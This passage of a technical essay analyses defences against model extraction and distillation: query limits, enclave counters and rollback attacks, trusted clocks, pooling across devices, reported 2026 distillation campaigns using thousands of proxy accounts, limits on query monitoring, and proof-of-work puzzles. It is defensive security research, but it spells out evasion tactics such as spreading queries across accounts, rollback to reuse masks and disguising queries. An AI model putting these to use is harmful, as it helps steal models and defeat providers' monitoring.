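| 12.2 million | 34 hours | 141 days | 33 years |
| 47.8 million | 5.5 days | 18 months | 131 years |
| 5.3 billion | 20 months | 169 years | 14,600 years |

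The counts differ so much mainly because the replies contain different amounts of information. A reply from the linear layer contains 4,096 numbers, while a label contains a few bits at most. Carlini and colleagues received one number per query and needed about 30 queries per parameter for the larger of their two networks in the table and about 92 for the smaller.

Restrictions on the output therefore make a query limit more useful. Rounding at N = 32, which users would not notice, raised the number of queries needed for networks of similar size from 370,000 to 7.7 million. At 1,000 queries a day, the attack would take 21 years instead of one. Noman and colleagues suggest combining rounding with rate limits or query auditing for this reason. At N = 16 and coarser, their attack failed even with several times as many queries, so a limit would have made no difference.

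Setting a limit just below the number of queries used in a published attack would be unwise, because attacks improve. Carlini and colleagues extracted a network of 210 parameters with about 66,000 queries, whereas an earlier attack by Rolnick and Körding had used 4.2 million and produced a much less accurate copy. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* reduced the number of critical points tested to find each neuron's sign from 200 to 15.

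Label-only attacks could also come to need fewer queries. Almost all of the 5.3 billion queries went into collecting bends in the decision boundary, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* identifies this step as the one to improve next. Collecting each bend took about 265,000 queries for a network with 784 inputs, or 338 per input. Chen and colleagues' figures for the second layer of their 64-input network work out at about 6,000 per bend, or 95 per input. The networks differ, so this isn't a fair comparison, but it suggests that there is room for improvement.

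### What honest users need

A limit has to allow for every query an honest user might make over the life of the device. The figures below are illustrative assumptions for three years of use.

| Use | Queries a day | Queries in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Photo app, 50 pictures a day | 50 | 55,000 |
| Speech recognizer, checking for a keyword every second | 86,400 | 95 million |
| Camera, 30 frames a second for an hour a day | 108,000 | 118 million |
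| Language model, 20 exchanges of 1,000 tokens a day | 20,000 token positions | 22 million token positions |

Limiting queries is easy for the photo app. A lifetime limit of 100,000 queries would never affect its users, and every ReLU attack in the table uses more than that.

The camera needs 40 times as many queries as the attack on the 100,480-parameter network. Its user would make as many queries as the attack, about three million, in 28 hours of filming. A limit of one query a second would stretch that attack to 34 days, but it would also make the camera useless. For a camera or a speech recognizer, a limit can only stop attacks that need hundreds of millions of queries or more. In the table, these are the label-only attacks on several layers, so a vendor who wants to rely on a limit for such products should return only labels.

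No limit in this range stops distillation with 500 labels. The photo app's users send that many in ten days.

The enclave's slowness acts as a rate limit. The fully shielded ResNet18 that Zhang and colleagues timed processed 7.67 images a second. At that speed, 5.3 billion queries would take 22 years, but three million would take four and a half days. Any speedup for users would also let an attacker complete queries faster.

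### One prompt can supply thousands of queries

Services usually count requests, but an attacker who uses regression needs input-output pairs, and one request can supply many of them because each token of the prompt gives one pair for every exposed linear layer.

Suppose a vendor allows 1,000 requests a day. With 500-token prompts, the owner can collect 500,000 input-output pairs a day, about 122 times the number needed to reconstruct a layer with 4,096 inputs. Nine such prompts, or one prompt of 4,097 tokens, are enough if the activations are independent. Ordinary text may require more because its activations are correlated, but an owner who can write the tensor directly can put a different test vector in each position.

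Convolutional layers have the same problem. The first layer of LeNet-5 applies each 5-by-5 kernel at 784 positions in the image. If the layer's inputs and outputs are exposed, one image gives 784 equations for a kernel's 25 weights and one bias, as long as the image has enough detail to make 26 of the equations independent.

The enclave can count token positions instead of requests, but no such limit is workable for an exposed linear layer. To keep the attacker below 4,097 pairs, the enclave would have to permanently stop answering after eight prompts of 500 tokens, which the assumed language model user would send on the first day.

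The stored-mask attack is nearly as hard to limit. In tests by Saini and colleagues, the shielded LLaMA-3 8B took 3.61 seconds to process a 128-token prompt, or about 35 tokens a second. If the enclave masks each position separately, normal operation sends 14,346 masked vectors through every layer in less than seven minutes. Slowing this attack to a month would mean limiting the user to fewer than 500 tokens a day.

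Limiting queries only helps once the other defenses have made each input-output pair much less informative. For a block with an activation function between its linear layers, we estimated earlier that measuring the slopes alone would take about 117 million queries. That is more than five times the 22 million token positions the assumed user would use in three years, so a limit could be set between the two numbers.

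### Counting inside an enclave

Hanzlik, Zhang and colleagues designed *MLCapsule* (2018) for vendors who want to charge per query even though the model runs on the customer's computer. The whole model runs inside an SGX enclave, so the customer's data stays on the machine and every query must pass through the vendor's code, which can count queries and stop answering when a paid allowance runs out. *Offline Model Guard* (2020), by Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues, uses a similar arrangement on Arm hardware. Its prototype recognized spoken keywords in real time on a development board without a network connection.

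When the model runs offline, the enclave has to keep the count itself. Its memory is erased when the device loses power, so it must save the count to a disk that the owner controls. Encryption stops the owner from reading or changing the saved file, but the owner can still copy it and restore the old copy later, which is called a rollback attack. If the allowance is a million queries, an owner who copies the file before the first query and restores it twice can make three million.

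The usual protection is a monotonic counter, a number in tamper-resistant hardware that can only increase. The enclave writes the counter's value into its saved file. When the enclave restarts, it compares the value in the file with the counter and rejects the file if its value is old. Many phones have a small area of replay-protected storage that can hold such a counter.

The enclave must raise the counter before it releases an answer. Otherwise the owner could read the answer and cut the power before the enclave records the query.

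Writing to permanent storage for every query is slow and wears the storage out, so the enclave might reserve 1,000 queries at a time. It raises the hardware counter once, then counts those queries in its own memory. If the power fails, the user loses whatever is left of the batch. An owner who starts two copies of the enclave from the same file gains no extra queries, as long as each copy has to reserve its own batches from the shared hardware counter.

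Rollback can do more damage if the saved file contains one-time masks. Suppose the enclave adds a stored mask m to an activation a and then rearranges the result into the secret order ρ, as in the TransLinkGuard design. An owner who restores the file can make the enclave use the same mask for two inputs. If the second input is zero, subtracting the replies gives

(a + m)ρ − (0 + m)ρ = aρ.

If a = (1, 2, 3), a difference of (2, 3, 1) shows where every value went. Numbering all 14,336 positions the same way would reveal the secret order of a LLaMA-3 8B layer with two queries instead of 14,346. This follows from the protocol's arithmetic, so a vendor who sends masks to a device in batches needs rollback protection even without a query limit.

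### Clocks that the owner cannot set

To enforce a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the enclave also needs a reliable clock. The owner controls the operating system's clock and can move it forward a day whenever the allowance runs out, so the enclave needs a hardware clock that the owner can't adjust or a signed time from the vendor's server.

To prevent the owner from replaying messages, the enclave can send a fresh random number with each request and accept only a reply that includes it. The owner can still delay the reply, but this only puts the enclave's estimate of the time behind the true time, so the next allowance arrives late.

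An enclave that is permanently offline and has no trusted clock can limit the total number of queries but not the number per day. The vendor has to choose a total large enough for years of honest use, and an attacker can use it all in the first week. As a compromise, the vendor can issue a month's allowance at a time and require the device to go online for the next one. The user then needs a connection once a month, and the vendor gets a rough record of how much each device is used.

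### Devices that hold the same model

A counter on one phone doesn't include queries made on another. If a vendor installs the same weights on a million phones, an attacker can buy several and combine the replies. If each phone allows 100,000 queries, 30 phones supply the three million that Carlini and colleagues needed. If the limit is 1,000, five phones supply enough to reconstruct the linear layer. The attacker can also query the phones in parallel, which shortens the attack.

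The vendor therefore has to set the limit for the model as a whole. If an attacker can plausibly obtain k devices and the attack needs Q queries, each device can safely answer fewer than Q/k queries. With three million queries and 100 devices, the limit is below 30,000 per device, too few for even the photo app's three years of use. Devices that report their use to a server could share a larger limit, but devices that stay offline can't.

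Vendors can prevent some pooling by giving each device its own secrets. In the stored-mask attack, the secret order on one phone doesn't reveal the different order on another, so the attacker needs all 14,346 queries from the same phone. However, Zhou and colleagues' Collapse attack compares several disguised versions of the same weights, and a vendor who disguises each copy differently would give the attacker those versions. Individual secrets also don't protect against attacks on the function the model computes, because that function is the same on every phone.

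Training slightly different weights for each device would interfere with exact recovery. But it would be expensive, and an attacker could still train one surrogate on the replies from all the devices.

### Accounts and distillation campaigns

The provider of a hosted service sees accounts, payments, network addresses and the timing of every request, and it can add up queries across all its customers. Reports from 2026 describe how attackers respond to this monitoring.

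In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The campaigns targeted the model's abilities in areas such as coding and tool use, and there is no suggestion that they tried to recover its weights.

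According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. The traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. The whole attack on the 100,480-parameter network used about as many queries as this traffic did on its peak day.

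Limits on individual accounts are weak because a campaign can spread its exchanges across many accounts. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account over the entire campaigns. At the summer peak, the average was below 860 per account per day. A daily limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have affected either kind of campaign if its exchanges were spread evenly.

The labs got their accounts through commercial proxy services that resell access. Anthropic describes networks that spread traffic over its own interface and other companies' cloud platforms, and replace each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, but they were of several types, which made it harder to see that they belonged together.

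Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts. A single prompt asking for careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it look suspicious when they come from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all target one narrow ability. The accounts linked to DeepSeek had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic used network addresses and request metadata to identify the labs, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

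Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes similar methods used against several American providers. Some requests went through aggregators, which sell access to many models through one interface and automatically hide details about the user. When a provider blocked one route, software switched to another. Companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

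The agencies advise providers to watch for accounts whose use is out of proportion to their subscription, new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large company. They also want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare records, because a campaign spread over all of them may look small to each. They further recommend subtly altering replies to suspected distillers, a perturbation aimed at particular customers, but note that the distilling companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

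Most of this evidence comes from the accusers. Anthropic describes the kinds of records it used without publishing them, and Internazionale reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The counts cover only the traffic Anthropic noticed. They are good evidence that distillers spread their queries over thousands of accounts, but they can't be used to estimate what share of campaigns a provider catches.

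Distillation remained a problem even for models with tighter protection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The only one involving its most capable Fable or Mythos models was a case of illicit distillation.

An offline enclave has almost none of these signals. It has no information about who paid for the device, where the device is or what other devices are doing, so any detection has to rely on the queries alone.

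### Can queries alone reveal an attack?

Some attacks, such as the one by Carlini and colleagues, are easy to recognize because they send many inputs that differ from each other far less than ordinary photographs do. An enclave could look for such inputs, but comparing each query with all earlier ones requires storing them. Three million inputs of 784 32-bit numbers take about 9.4 GB, while a first-generation SGX enclave has 128 MB of memory. Storing a sample or a compressed summary would save space, but the record would still need rollback protection to prevent the owner from erasing it by restoring an old file.

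An attacker can also disguise the queries. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) studied defenses meant to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. Karchmer proved that, for some models, no efficient defense of this kind can both let honest clients use the model freely and stop every client who is extracting it.

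The proof uses a technique called covert learning. Someone who can choose related inputs can learn a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, much more easily than someone who sees only random examples. A covert attacker hides the relationships between the inputs by combining them with secret random-looking values. The queries look like random inputs to anyone who doesn't know the secret values, but the attacker can still use the replies to reconstruct the tree. A defense that accepts an honest client with random inputs must therefore accept the attacker too.

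The theorem applies only when the model is equivalent to a decision tree of moderate size, the honest clients' inputs follow a simple distribution, such as independent random bits, and the defense runs in a reasonable time. It also relies on a strong form of the learning-parity-with-noise assumption, which is roughly that no efficient method can tell certain noisy equations about a secret from random data. Maverick's masks rely on the same type of assumption.

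The theorem rules out proving that a query monitor will catch every extraction attack on every model, though a monitor may still catch the known attacks on a particular model. Photographs and sentences are nothing like independent random bits, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to disguise an attack on an image classifier.

The theorem also covers only what a defender can learn from the queries. It does not cover payment records and network addresses, which Anthropic relied on heavily, or a fixed limit on the number of queries. A low enough limit stops a disguised attack, but it also stops any honest client who needs more queries.

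### Making each query cost computation

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues, 2022) proposed adding computing time to each query by making the user's computer solve a puzzle before the user can read the prediction. Typically, the computer has to find a number that, when combined with the query and hashed, gives a result starting with a certain number of zero bits. It can only find this number by trial and error. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected work, but the server can check a solution with a single calculation.

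The puzzle's difficulty depends on how much the queries appear to reveal. Dziedzic and colleagues measure this with a tool from differential privacy, in which several models trained on separate parts of the private data vote on each answer. The puzzle is easy when nearly all of them agree, because the answer then depends little on any one part of the data, and harder when they disagree. In their experiments, the puzzles multiplied attackers' computing effort by up to 100 and regular users' by at most about two.

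The method assumes that attackers' queries look more revealing than those of honest users. An attacker with the same kind of data as the users would get similar puzzles. The puzzles also get harder as a user's queries accumulate, so an attacker with thousands of accounts can start again at the initial difficulty on each.

Puzzles can increase the computation an attack requires without preventing it. If each of the three million queries took ten seconds of work, one computer would need 343 days, but 343 computers could finish in a day. The factor of 100 may not apply to cryptanalytic attacks, because the experiments tested attackers who train copies.

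Proof of work was designed for public interfaces, but it also works in an offline enclave without a trusted clock. The enclave can check the puzzle solution itself, and the owner can't speed up the work by changing the time. The enclave would still need a monotonic counter to track how difficult the next puzzle should be. The puzzle also has to be easy enough for an honest user's phone, but an attacker can solve it on a rack of much faster machines.
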